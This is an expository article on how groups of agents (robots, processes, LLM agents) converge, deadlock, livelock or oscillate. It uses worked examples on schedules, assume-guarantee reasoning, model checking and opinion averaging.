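# Convergence in multi-agent systems: when collective beliefs, plans and commitments reach stable states

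## What it means for a group of agents to settle

A multi-agent system is a group of agents (robots, programs, people) that each act on their own information and affect one another. Robots in a warehouse share aisles. Internet routers exchange information about which paths are open. Several copies of a language model may argue over a question before the system returns an answer. Each agent revises its beliefs, plans and commitments partly in response to the others, which are revising theirs in response to it. The group converges when these revisions stop and further interaction no longer changes the outcome.

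Distributed computing, control theory and economics have each developed a theory of how groups of agents settle, and the terms differ between fields. In *Exact size counting in uniform population protocols in nearly logarithmic time* (2018), a protocol for very simple agents that meet in pairs converges when all agents show the same output and never change it again. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two chatbots converge when they start repeating each other's sentences. Most of the terms are easier to define with a small example.

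### Two robots in a corridor

Two robots meet head-on in lane A of a corridor with two lanes, A and B. Both follow the same rule: if blocked, change lane.

A group's joint state at a given moment consists of the beliefs, plans and commitments of all its agents, plus any record they share. Here it is the pair of lanes, so there are four joint states: AA, AB, BA and BB. The update rule is how an agent computes its next state from its present state and what it observes. The schedule is the order in which agents act and messages arrive. It is synchronous if all agents act at once and asynchronous otherwise.

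If the robots apply the rule synchronously, each finds the other in its way and changes lanes, which takes AA to BB. They are face to face again, so both move back, and the cycle repeats forever. If they act in turn, the first robot moves to lane B, the joint state becomes BA, and the two drive past each other after a single step. The two runs differ only in their schedule.

Taking turns helps only if the second robot sees what the first one has done. Daggitt and Griffin (2020), in *Dynamic asynchronous iterations*, describe a schedule with two functions. One lists the agents that act at each moment, and the other gives, for each pair of agents, when the sender sent the newest message that the receiver holds. Messages may arrive late, out of order, twice or not at all, but not before they are sent. Late messages can put both robots in the same lane of the corridor even when they take strict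 turns. Robot 1 moves to lane B, but robot 2 still holds the old message that puts robot 1 in lane A, so it moves to lane B as well. If messages always arrive only after both robots have had a turn, the robots keep switching lanes forever.

Choosing at random breaks the symmetry. If each blocked robot changes lane with probability 1/2 and both act at once, exactly one of them moves in two of the four equally likely outcomes, so each round clears the way with probability 1/2. The robots are still stuck after $k$ rounds with probability $2^{-k}$, and they pass after two rounds on average. Robots that act in turn are slightly slower under this rule, needing two turns on average where the plain rule needed one.

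*Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization* (Devismes, Tixeuil and Yamashita, 2007) analyses the same problem in a computer network. Two neighbouring machines are tied for leader. Each holds one bit, which it may flip as long as the two bits are equal. If only one machine flips its bit, the election is settled, but if both flip at once, they are tied again. The paper proves that a coin toss before every action solves all problems of this kind, provided that the group has finitely many joint states and that from each of them at least one possible run reaches a good state and stays good.

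Acting in turn does not always allow a group to settle. The same paper describes two machines that must act simultaneously to do so. In effect, each holds one end of a crate. A machine lifts its end if both ends are down, and lowers its end if it is up and the other is down. If both machines act at once when the crate is on the floor, they raise it in one step. If they take turns, one machine lifts its end, then lowers it because the other end is still down, and this cycle repeats forever.

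Pedestrians do the corridor dance too. *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem* (Johnson, 2019) examines the dance between agents that have momentum. In a driving simulator, a human held the throttle fully open toward a stationary cyclist while a collision-avoidance system kept braking. The car's speed rose and fell as the driver and the system counteracted each other, and in the run without any mitigation the car hit the cyclist.

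### What counts as coming to rest

A fixed point is a joint state that the update rules leave unchanged. A group can have fixed points and never reach one. The corridor has two, AB and BA, but the synchronous robots alternate between AA and BB. Convergence means that, from every allowed start and under every allowed schedule, the group either reaches or approaches a fixed point, or enters a target set of states and stays there. Proofs of convergence often use a ranking function, a quantity bounded below that decreases at every step until the group settles.

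The allowed schedules must exclude any on which no agent ever acts, or almost nothing would converge. Daggitt and Griffin count pseudocycles, which are stretches of time long enough for every agent to replace all its old information with information from within the stretch and then act at least once. They define an iteration as convergent if there is a fixed point $x^*$ and a number $k^*$ such that, from every start in the given set, any schedule with at least $k^*$ pseudocycles brings the group to $x^*$ and keeps it there. They consider only rules with a single fixed point. The corridor example has two, and either is acceptable, so its target is the set containing both.

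Daggitt and Griffin also let agents join and leave, as internet routers do all the time. Any claim of convergence can then cover only periods when the membership and the rules don't change, and a message from an agent that has already left can still disrupt the ones that remain.

The plain corridor rule is guaranteed to converge if robots act one at a time on up-to-date information, but not if they can move simultaneously. Because convergence depends on the schedule in this way, *Introducing the Self-Stabilizing SLEEPING Model* (2026) defines self-stabilization, which is recovery from an arbitrary starting state, only relative to a named scheduler. Devismes and colleagues distinguish certain convergence, where every run reaches a stable state even under the least favorable schedule, from possible convergence, where at least one run from each starting state does. When simultaneous moves are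 allowed, the plain corridor rule has only possible convergence.

A group can also approach a fixed point without ever reaching it. Suppose two agents hold the numbers 0 and 1, and in each round each moves a quarter of the way toward the other. The gap halves every round, so both numbers approach 1/2 but never reach it. A group terminates in finite time if it reaches its final state after finitely many steps and has nothing left to do. In distributed computing, an algorithm is called "silent" if every run ends this way.

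Some groups should keep changing state even after they settle. For example, machines that pass a single token around a ring, so that each holds it again and again, change their joint state at every step. They settle when the number of tokens stays at exactly one. *Self-Stabilizing Distributed Cooperative Reset* (2019) calls a set of states an attractor if every run enters it, whatever the starting state, and no step leaves it. A fixed point that every run reaches is an attractor with one member.

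Convergence with probability 1 allows runs that never settle, as long as their total probability is zero. The coin-tossing robots could both move in every round forever, but the probability of that is zero. The guarantee has no time limit, so it can be much weaker than it sounds. *Stochastic well-structured transition systems* (2025) gives the example of an epidemic with one doctor. Agents meet in random pairs, an infected agent infects any healthy one it meets except the doctor, and the doctor cures any infected agent. The only state that can last is the one in which everybody is healthy, and the group reaches it with probability 1. But with 100 agents, 10 of them infected, the next change is 89 times as likely to be a new infection as a cure. If everyone but the doctor starts out infected, the expected time to full health grows exponentially with the size of the group.

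A still weaker form of settling is for only the time average to converge. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, simulated four people in a line. The two at the ends are stubborn and always hold the opinions 0 and 1. The two in the middle meet a neighbour at random times and move halfway toward that neighbour's opinion. Their opinions never stop fluctuating, but each person's average opinion over time converges. Each long-run average is the mean of the neighbours' averages. If $a$ is the average for the person next to the 0 and $b$ is the average for the person next to the 1, then $a = (0+b)/2$ and $b = (a+1)/2$, which gives $a = 1/3$ and $b = 2/3$.

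Convergence of the agents' average positions can mean very little. Suppose two robots are blocking each other in a corridor and keep switching lanes at the same time. Each spends half its time in each lane, so their average positions converge to the line down the middle of the corridor, but neither robot gets past.

### How groups fail to settle

The swapping robots are in a cycle, or oscillation, which is a sequence of joint states that repeats without end. A cycle that blocks the work is a form of livelock, in which agents keep acting but the group makes no progress. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis on warehouse logistics, describes two storage machines that need the same shelf and keep retreating to let each other in. Not every livelock is a cycle, because agents can also keep dodging one another without returning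 to an earlier position.

Negotiating agents can also keep changing their offers without getting closer to agreement. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a scheduling dispute among LLM agents, whose update rule is a large language model applied to a prompt and a history. The agents had to fit both a performance and a silence for prayer into about half an hour at a festival. One agent offered 30 minutes for the performance in round 3, 15 in round 5 and 10 from round 7, with more silence each time. Another agent summarised the conflict but had no power to decide it. After ten rounds, the group's convergence score was still 2 to 3 out of 10, and the group was no closer to a timetable.

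If the corridor rule is instead "if blocked, wait until the other robot moves", the robots end up in deadlock, a state in which every agent waits for another and none can act. AA is now a stable fixed point. The robots have converged but will never reach the other end of the corridor, so proving that a system settles does not prove that it works. In larger groups, the waits form a ring in which each agent holds something the next one needs.

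Agents can converge even if they settle on different values, in which case their disagreement is stable. Two agents with opinions of 0.1 and 0.9 will stay where they are if each ignores any opinion more than 0.3 away from its own. Whether that is a failure depends on the task. A jury needs one verdict, but the corridor robots get past each other because they end up in different lanes.

In endless drift, the joint state never settles or repeats. This happens when two bidders with unlimited money each keep topping the other's last offer by one. Conversations between language models can repeat or drift. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, pairs of models talked for 25 turns from each of 50 opening sentences. In 35 cases they fell into a loop, each model reproducing the other's last output. The other 15 never looped, and some wandered off topic.

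### Beliefs, plans, commitments and records

The definition of settling depends on what the agents hold. Beliefs converge if the belief $x_i(t)$ of every agent $i$ at time $t$ tends to some limit $x_i$ as $t$ grows. Consensus is the stronger condition that all these limits are equal. The agents at 0.1 and 0.9 converge without reaching consensus, while the two people in the middle of the line do neither.

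Plans converge when they are compatible and no agent is still revising its own. Two robots that each plan to stay in lane A whatever the other does have stopped revising, but their plans still conflict, so they have not converged. Agents with their own goals may stop revising because they have reached an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no agent would gain by changing only its own.

A commitment is an obligation of one agent (the debtor) to another (the creditor) to bring something about, usually under a condition. Commitments converge by ending rather than by approaching a limit. A group's commitments have converged when each one has been fulfilled, cancelled or released, and both parties record the same outcome. If a delivery robot records a parcel as delivered but the customer's agent records it as still owed, the robot takes no further action, the customer's agent waits, and the two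 can stay that way indefinitely without having converged.

A mission record is the shared or copied account of which tasks are open, claimed, done or abandoned. It converges when the mission's status no longer changes and all copies become equal once updates stop. Equal copies alone are not enough, because every copy may list a task as claimed by robot 7 when robot 7 broke down an hour ago. The nearest formal treatment is in *Benefit of Self-Stabilizing Protocols in Eventually Consistent Key-Value Stores* (2018), on programs that run over replicated data. In that paper, silent stabilization means that every run reaches the intended set of states and the program then has no action left to execute.

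### Settled, agreed, right, and aware of having finished

These four facts about a group are separate, though people tend to take "converged" to mean all of them. An agent knows the group has finished if it can infer, from its own state and the messages it has received, that nothing further will change.

A group can reach a majority, or even full agreement, without being stable. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three language models working on a problem whose answer is 13. In one round they answer 17, 17 and 13. After reading each other's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13 in the next. A majority vote after the earlier round would have selected 17, a wrong answer that lost its majority one round later. A group can also abandon a right answer: all three models might say 13, and one might change its answer a round later. Without stability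 there is no awareness either, because nobody can know that a group has finished when it hasn't, but agreement and correctness can both hold for the moment. *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming* (2026) reports a similar case, in which 12 pairings of a designer model with a programmer model wrote a small game. Several pairs that used the same model in both roles showed high alignment with each other but did not sustain correct code.

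When a task has more than one right answer, agents can all settle on correct answers and still disagree. *Counting in Population Protocols on Graphs* (2026) considers agents that estimate the logarithm of their group's size to within 10. If the true figure is 20, one agent may stop at 15 and another at 25, and both are correct.

A group can settle on a wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer is not 17, but all three models answer 17, vote to stop, and stop. Their answers are stable and unanimous, and each model can detect from the vote that the group has finished. The classical definition of consensus allows this. Ruan and colleagues restate its three conditions: every working agent eventually decides (termination), no two decide differently (agreement), and the value they decide on was proposed by a working agent (validity). Validity restricts only where the value came from, so, as they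 point out, the weakest agent's answer satisfies it.

*Counting in Population Protocols on Graphs* presents a protocol in which agents settle, with high probability, on the exact size of their group. They lack only awareness that they have settled, since an agent that already stores the right number cannot tell whether it is final. *Message complexity of population protocols* (2020) distinguishes convergence from stabilization. A run converges at the step from which the output stays correct, and it stabilizes at the step from which the output cannot become incorrect. Between those steps, the output is correct and will remain so in that run, but a different order of meetings could still make it incorrect.

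Giving agents a "finished" flag may not help. In the epidemic with one doctor, reaching full health takes exponential time, but an agent with an explicit final state must enter it within polynomial expected time or permanently lose the chance to do so. *Stochastic well-structured transition systems* concludes that such a flag signals completion too early in all but an exponentially small share of runs.

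### What a limit on rounds gives

Builders of LLM agent systems often avoid the detection problem by stopping after a fixed number of rounds. The limit guarantees that the run ends and caps its cost, but it doesn't ensure that the last joint state is a fixed point. For example, stopping the swapping robots after 50 rounds leaves them face to face in lane A, exactly as they started.

A limit on rounds is a sound choice when someone has worked out how fast the group converges. With a limit of ten rounds, the coin-tossing robots fail to pass with probability 1/1024. No such formula is available for language models, and the right limit varies with the task. Ruan and colleagues measured an average of 2.0 rounds to convergence on school mathematics problems, 2.3 on a broad knowledge test and 4.1 on competition mathematics. A limit of four rounds would therefore waste rounds on the easier questions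 and stop some of the harder ones before the group converged.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) dismisses the limit on rounds as a "blind counter" and proposes stopping when the output's meaning no longer changes and its quality passes a check. The protocol of Ruan and colleagues can require an agreement to last for a set number of rounds before committing to it. Both tests are better than a counter because they use the agents' answers. But they can still mistake a, temporary agreement for a lasting one, unless something about the agents guarantees that an answer that has held for several rounds will not change later.

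An experiment needs a time limit, so it matters how experimenters score the runs that reach it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), LLM agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on a number, and a run ended early if at least two thirds of them voted to stop. A run counted as valid consensus if it stopped with all honest agents on the same value and at least one of them had started with that value. It counted as invalid consensus if it stopped in any other state, and as no consensus if time ran out. This scoring distinguishes groups that settled from those that were forced to stop. A time-out means that the group had not voted to stop by round 50. The group may have been cycling, drifting, one round short of agreement, or already in agreement but without enough votes to stop.

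## Why agents that are each correct can fail together

An agent's specification usually combines an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. The agent is locally correct if it keeps the guarantee whenever the assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that guarantees to issue refunds only within an authorised limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid information about the limit. If the service supplies the wrong figure, the agent may pay out far too much and still be locally correct.

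An agent cannot enforce the assumption it makes about its surroundings. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, point out that a system cannot stop its user from pressing two keys at once, so it can only guarantee that it will work properly if the user presses one key at a time. In a group, each agent is part of every other agent's surroundings, so one agent's action can make another's assumption false. For example, each of the corridor robots would have cleared the way if the other had stayed put.

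### Promises that depend on one another

Suppose two agents are connected only to each other. Agent 1 promises never to send a "1" as long as nobody sends it a "2", and agent 2 promises never to send a "2" as long as nobody sends it a "1". Abadi and Lamport show that neither agent ever sends its forbidden message, although the argument looks circular because each promise holds only if the other does. If either agent ever sent its forbidden message, there would be a first time. The agent that sent it would not yet have received a forbidden message, so its assumption would still hold and it would be breaking its promise, which a correct agent never does.

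The argument needs a strict reading of "as long as". If the promise were a plain if-then statement about the whole run, both agents could send their forbidden messages at the same instant without breaking their promises, because each agent's assumption about the other would be false. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, ruled this out by requiring the guarantee to hold at the start, and after each message if the assumption held before that message. A proof can then go through the run one message at a time.

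If the promises use "eventually" instead of "never", agent 1 promises to eventually send a "1" if it eventually receives a "2", and agent 2 promises to eventually send a "2" if it eventually receives a "1". When the two are connected and each waits for the other's message before sending its own, both wait forever, even though both keep their promises.

Safety properties require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties require that something good eventually happens. A violation of a safety property has a first moment, and the agent that acted at that moment is to blame. A liveness property can fail without any such moment. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, call these failures "sins of omission" and illustrate them with two one-line programs. One program repeatedly copies $d$ into $c$, and the other copies $c$ into $d$. Both variables start at 0. Each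 program keeps its variable at 0 if the other does, and both variables do stay at 0. Each program also eventually sets its variable to 1 if the other does, but neither variable ever becomes 1.

A deadline turns the promise to send into a safety property. Suppose each agent must send by minute 10 unless the other is already late. At minute 9 neither is late, so both must send within the next minute. An agent still waiting at minute 10 has broken its promise, so the two idle agents no longer count as correct.

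Abadi and Lamport's main theorem allows circular reasoning when all the assumptions are safety properties, even if some guarantees are liveness properties. An agent may therefore promise to send eventually on the assumption that the other never sends garbage, but not on the assumption that the other eventually sends, so at least one agent has to be willing to send first. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* shows that several valid rules for combining promises cannot prove some true statements about the combined system, most of them about liveness.

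Using only safety properties would avoid the problem, but a system that does nothing satisfies all of them. The restriction is still useful. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes two learning agents that each choose 0 or 1, where the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. The team earns most when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. A filter that permits only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does would confine both to 0. If agent 2 commits to always choosing 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1. The method allows such commitments to depend on one another circularly, which is sound because they are all safety properties and the method certifies the whole set at once.

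### Too many correct corrections

A group can also fail because all its agents do the right thing at the same time. Suppose a tank holds 8 litres too much water. Each of $n$ pumps reads the level and removes a fraction $k$ of the surplus, or adds the same fraction of any shortage. If $e(t)$ is the error in round $t$ and all the pumps act at once, then

$$e(t+1) = e(t) - nk\,e(t) = (1-nk)\,e(t).$$

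The error shrinks only if $1-nk$ lies strictly between $-1$ and 1, which means that $nk$ must lie between 0 and 2. With $k = 1$, each pump corrects the whole error it sees:

| Pumps | Each round multiplies the error by | Error in litres, round by round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 8, −8, 8, −8 |
| 3 | −2 | 8, −16, 32, −64 |

All the pumps run the same program, and each is locally correct, because its adjustment would remove the whole error if nothing else changed the level. A single pump therefore reaches the target level in one step. When several pumps act at once, each one changes the level the others are trying to correct. With two pumps the level oscillates forever, and with three the error doubles every round.

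Setting $k = 1/n$ fixes this. The corrections then add up to exactly the error, and the tank is right after one round. But each pump needs the correct value of $n$. If five pumps use $k = 1/5$, adding five more with the same $k$ raises $nk$ to 2 and the oscillation returns. Overestimating $n$ is safer but slower. Five pumps with $k = 1/100$ multiply the error by 0.95 each round and need 14 rounds to halve it.

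If the pumps take turns, $k$ can be chosen without knowing $n$, provided that each pump reads the level after the previous one has finished. Each turn multiplies the error by $1-k$, so the error shrinks for any $k$ between 0 and 2. With $k = 1$, the first pump corrects the whole error and leaves nothing for the others to correct. If all the pumps take their readings before the first one acts, taking turns makes no difference, and the round multiplies the error by $1-nk$ again.

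Delay makes the condition stricter. If every reading is one round old, the rule becomes

$$e(t+1) = e(t) - nk\,e(t-1),$$

and the error dies away only if $nk$ lies between 0 and 1. The choice $k = 1/n$, which was perfect with fresh readings, now gives 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8, 8, 0 and so on forever. Even a single pump does this. Halving the correction to $k = 1/(2n)$ gives 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1, 0, and the swings fade. In general, with readings $d$ rounds old, $nk$ must stay below $2\sin\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}$, which is 2 for fresh readings, 1 for a delay of one round and about 0.62 for two. Agents with older information have to correct less at a time.

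### Everyone waits for a fork

The standard example of deadlock comes from Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. They alternate between thinking and eating, and eating takes two forks. Each philosopher picks up the left fork, then the right, eats, and puts both down. If all five get hungry at the same moment, each picks up the left fork and waits for the right one, which a neighbour is holding. They put forks down only after eating, so all five wait forever.

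Each philosopher is locally correct because each will eat and then release both forks if the neighbours eventually release theirs. The assumption about the neighbours is a liveness property, and the five guarantees depend on one another in a circle.

Dijkstra breaks the circle in a later note, *Two starvation-free solutions of a general exclusion problem*, by numbering the forks and having each philosopher pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. With forks 0 to 4, four philosophers behave as before. The fifth sits between forks 4 and 0 and now has to reach for fork 0 first.

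To see why this removes deadlock, suppose a philosopher waits forever for fork $p$. Some neighbour must be holding it forever. Meals end, so that neighbour isn't eating and must be waiting for another fork, $q$. Everyone picks up forks in increasing order, so $q$ is greater than $p$. By the same reasoning, the philosopher holding $q$ must be waiting for a higher-numbered fork, and so on. The number of forks is finite, so this chain can't continue indefinitely, and nobody can wait forever. The proof assumes that every meal ends and that the others don't pass over a waiting philosopher forever when a fork becomes free.

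Dijkstra called the trick "ugly" because the numbering is arbitrary, and accepted it only where waits are rare and short. The trick can also cause long queues. One philosopher may be eating while three others each hold one fork and wait for a second, and the fifth waits with none, although the table has enough forks for two to eat at once. Chandy and Misra instead record who has priority over whom in a graph that never contains a cycle. The priorities change over time so that the same philosopher does not win every conflict.

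Making agents give way instead of waiting can replace deadlock with livelock. Dijkstra describes processes that use a shared counter to decide who may enter a section of code that only one may run at a time. Each process adds 1 to the counter. It enters if the counter was at 0, and otherwise subtracts the 1 and tries again. Two processes never enter together, so the safety property holds. But they can keep each other out forever, with the counter alternating between 1 and 2. He calls this "After you"-"After you" blocking.

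Designers can also rule out deadlock by first writing a plan for the whole group. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) derives each agent's program from one global workflow and guarantees that the programs cannot deadlock. The paper does not cover model calls that never return, which it leaves to future work. The proof about numbered forks has a similar limit, because it assumes that every meal ends.

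### Proving that a group settles

A small program in *Conjoining Specifications* shows how a ranking function, a quantity that steadily falls, proves that a group of agents settles. Two agents hold positive whole numbers, $a$ and $b$. Whenever $a$ is larger, the first agent subtracts $b$ from $a$, and whenever $b$ is larger, the second agent subtracts $a$ from $b$. Starting from 12 and 18, the numbers become 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, and neither agent can subtract again.

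The sum $a+b$ is a ranking function here, falling from 30 to 18 to 12. Every subtraction lowers it by at least 1, and it can never fall below 2, so the subtractions must end, which can happen only when $a = b$. Proving that the result is also right requires an invariant, a fact that no step changes. Subtracting one number from the other leaves their greatest common divisor unchanged, so the agents settle on the greatest common divisor of the numbers they started with.

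If the quantity is not a whole number, it can fall at every step and never reach its target, just as the sequence 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/3, 1 + 1/4, ... never gets below 1. A proof then needs a minimum rate of decrease. The size of the pumps' error decreases at such a rate when $nk$ lies strictly between 0 and 2, because each round multiplies it by the same factor below 1. A group that cycles outside its target set has no ranking function, because the quantity would have to fall at every step and still return to its earlier value when the group returned to an earlier state.

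Even the subtracting agents depend on the schedule. At 12 and 18 only the second agent can move, so if it never gets a turn, the numbers never change. Proofs therefore assume fairness. German and Sistla (1992), in *Reasoning about Systems with Many Processes*, call a run fair if every agent that is infinitely often able to act does act infinitely often. Under this assumption a whole-number ranking function doesn't have to fall at every step, as long as it never rises and, until the group settles, some agent has a move that lowers it and keeps that move until it acts. Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982), in *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, likewise separate safety from liveness. They prove safety properties by induction on the number of messages, and liveness properties by methods similar to those for proving that an ordinary program terminates.

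For agents that choose at random, a lower bound on the chance of success can take the place of a ranking function. Suppose that from every joint state, whatever has happened before, the group finishes within $k$ steps with probability at least $p$. (Here $k$ counts steps and has nothing to do with the pumps.) The group is then still unfinished after $k$ steps with probability at most $1-p$, after $2k$ steps with probability at most $(1-p)^2$, and so on. The average time $T$ to finish therefore satisfies

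$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le k\left(1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{k}{p}.$$

For the coin-tossing robots, $k = 1$ and $p = 1/2$, which gives the average of two rounds. Now suppose ten agents share a radio channel and a round succeeds if exactly one transmits. If each transmits with probability 1/2, a round succeeds with probability 10/1024 and the group needs about 102 rounds on average. If each transmits with probability 1/10, the probability of success rises to 0.39 and the average falls to 2.6 rounds. As with the pumps, agents can make a better choice if they know how many others there are.

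If a group has finitely many joint states and can finish from each of them, some $k$ and $p$ exist, so the average time to finish is finite. It can still be very long, as in the epidemic with one doctor.

### Searching every joint state

A program called a model checker can also search for failures directly. It treats each joint state as a point in a graph and draws an arrow from one state to another if the group can move between them in a single step. It then follows every arrow from the allowed initial states. A safety property fails if the search reaches a bad state. Deadlock shows up as a state in which the group has unfinished work but no agent can act.

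Failure to converge can appear as a loop. In a finite graph, an infinite run must visit some state more than once, so the checker looks for reachable loops that pass through a state outside the target set. It discards loops that no fair schedule could follow forever, such as the one in which the second subtracting agent never gets its turn. In the plain corridor, it would find the loop from AA to BB and back within a few steps. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) gave a method that can take fairness into account and whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

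*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model checker to repair plans for groups of LLM agents. A language model drafts the messages and locks that the agents will use, and the checker tries every order of events within set limits. Where an agent has a choice, such as approving a document or asking for revisions, the checker follows both branches. When it finds a fault, it returns the exact steps that led there, and the language model revises the plan. In a task where seven agents were writing a survey paper, the checker found that a central agent could finish before another had completed its revisions, which left three more agents stuck. After two repairs, the checker explored 7.7 million states and found no fault. None of the 48 tasks the team ran needed more than four repairs.

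The checks in *TraceFix* cover deadlock and other safety properties, but not livelock or guaranteed completion. They also apply to the plan rather than to the agents carrying it out. The system blocks messages and locks that are not in the plan, but it doesn't stop agents from taking steps out of order, which still caused some runs to deadlock. Conventional software has a similar problem. *TLA-Verus* (2026) notes that nothing obliges programmers to update a model when they change the code it describes.

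The size of the graph is a more basic limit. If each of $n$ agents has $m$ possible states, the group can have up to $m^n$ joint states, and messages in transit add more. In the tests by Xia and colleagues, the dining philosophers' problem had 336 states with three philosophers and about 867,000 with seven, so each added philosopher multiplied the number by about seven. At that rate, twenty philosophers would have about $10^{17}$ states. Engineers therefore check small groups and hope that the result carries over to larger ones. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a protocol for LLM agents that share a document, which its author checked with three agents and about 2,400 states. The author believes that it also works with ten agents, but has not verified this and does not claim it.

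Emerson and Namjoshi warn in *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Synchronous Systems* that success with a few agents does not show that larger groups are free of errors. For example, with $k = 0.3$, any group of up to six pumps brings the tank to the right level, but with seven pumps, $nk$ is 2.1 and the error grows by a tenth every round.

In general, no checker can cover groups of every size at once, as Apt and Kozen proved in 1986. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) sketches a short proof using Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer, which read and write symbols on a tape. For any Turing machine, each agent can simulate one cell of the tape by storing its symbol and passing messages to the neighbours on its left and right. If the machine halts, it has used only finitely many cells, so a group of that size will reach a joint state that shows the machine halting.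 If the machine never halts, no group of any size will reach such a state. A checker that worked for all sizes could therefore determine whether any Turing machine halts, which is known to be impossible.

This result does not apply to some kinds of group. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, surveys cases in which checking a small group is enough to verify all larger ones. For agents that pass a single blank token around a ring, it is enough to check rings of between two and five agents, depending on the property, whatever program the agents run. This guarantee does not hold if the token can carry information. For identical agents that broadcast to everybody, an algorithm can decide safety properties for all sizes, but no algorithm can decide liveness properties. Even for safety, the worst cases are impractical to check because the time needed grows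 faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

Nobody has a general method for avoiding the joint search with LLM agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) proposes specifying an assumption and a guarantee for each agent and then combining these specifications, as engineers do for other concurrent systems. It describes adapting this approach to agents with unpredictable outputs as an open challenge.

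### Would it be enough to test each agent thoroughly?

Testing each agent alone, however thoroughly, would not reveal these failures. A pump with $k = 1$ passes every test run on it alone, and a philosopher passes every test in which its neighbours are not hungry. More tests of this kind would only add evidence that the agent keeps its guarantee when its assumption holds, which is already true.

The objection is better if each agent is tested against everything the others might do. An agent that passed would be safe alongside any others, but this standard is usually too strict to be useful. It rules out the best joint action in the example from Adalat and colleagues. No dining philosopher could meet it either, because none can be sure of eating if the neighbours may keep their forks forever.

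The remaining option is to test the whole group, which catches common failures. The pumps' oscillation would show up in the first trial with two pumps. Faults that depend on the order of events are harder to find. Xia and colleagues note that a protocol can succeed in every observed run and still stall under an untested order. Two agents that each take ten steps can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and three such agents in about 5.6 trillion. A million different test runs with three agents would cover less than a millionth of the possible orders. Many orders lead to the same result, but testers rarely know in advance which ones matter.

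## Proofs about beliefs: when exchanging opinions ends in agreement

For some groups, a proof can cover every starting state and every group size at once, which testing cannot do. The best understood of these are groups in which each agent holds a number, such as an estimate or a probability, and repeatedly replaces it with an average of the numbers it hears. The social psychologist John French proposed a simple version of this rule in 1956 to study power in groups. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the general version in 1974 as a way for a panel of experts to reach a single probability.

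### Averaging

Let $x_i(t)$ be the opinion of agent $i$ in round $t$, and let $w_{ij}$ be the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights sum to 1. All agents act at once:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t), \quad\text{or in short}\quad x(t+1) = Wx(t),$$

where $W$ is the table of weights with one row for each agent.

An average never lies outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the highest opinion in the group cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall. The gap between them cannot grow, but it can stay the same. If two agents copy each other at the same time, then $W = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$, and from a start of (1, 0) they alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0) forever. Taking turns prevents this, as it did with the corridor robots. If agent 1 copies first, both hold 0 after one step.

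Two conditions together rule out such cycles. The network must be connected, so that every agent's opinion can reach every other agent, directly or through others. It must also be aperiodic, which means that the lengths of the loops that carry an opinion back to its origin have no common factor above 1. The only loop in the copying pair has length 2, so agent 1's first opinion affects agent 2 in odd rounds and agent 1 in even rounds. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2007) gives an example with three agents. Agent 1 listens equally to agents 2 and 3, agent 2 copies agent 1, and agent 3 copies agent 2. The loops have lengths 2 and 3, so the group converges even though no agent gives any weight to its own opinion. If agent 3 copies agent 1 instead, every loop has even length and the opinions can alternate forever. In a connected network, one agent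 that gives its own opinion some weight is enough to prevent this, because it adds a loop of length 1.

Under both conditions, there is some number of rounds $k$ after which every agent's opinion depends on everybody's first opinion. Let $\delta$ be the smallest weight that any agent's opinion then gives to any first opinion. If the first opinions ran from $m$ to $M$, every agent now gives weight at least $\delta$ to the lowest of them, so no opinion is above $\delta m + (1-\delta)M$. Likewise, no opinion is below $\delta M + (1-\delta)m$. The gap between the highest and lowest opinions is now at most $(1-2\delta)(M-m)$, and every further $k$ rounds shrink it by at least the same factor. The gap is therefore a ranking function with a guaranteed rate of decrease, and the group must approach consensus.

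Now suppose that agent 1 weighs both opinions equally, while agent 2 gives agent 1 a quarter of the weight and keeps three quarters for itself:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.3438 | 0.3281 | 0.0156 |

The smallest weight is 1/4, so by the argument above, the gap must at least halve each round. It actually falls by a factor of four each round, and both opinions approach 1/3.

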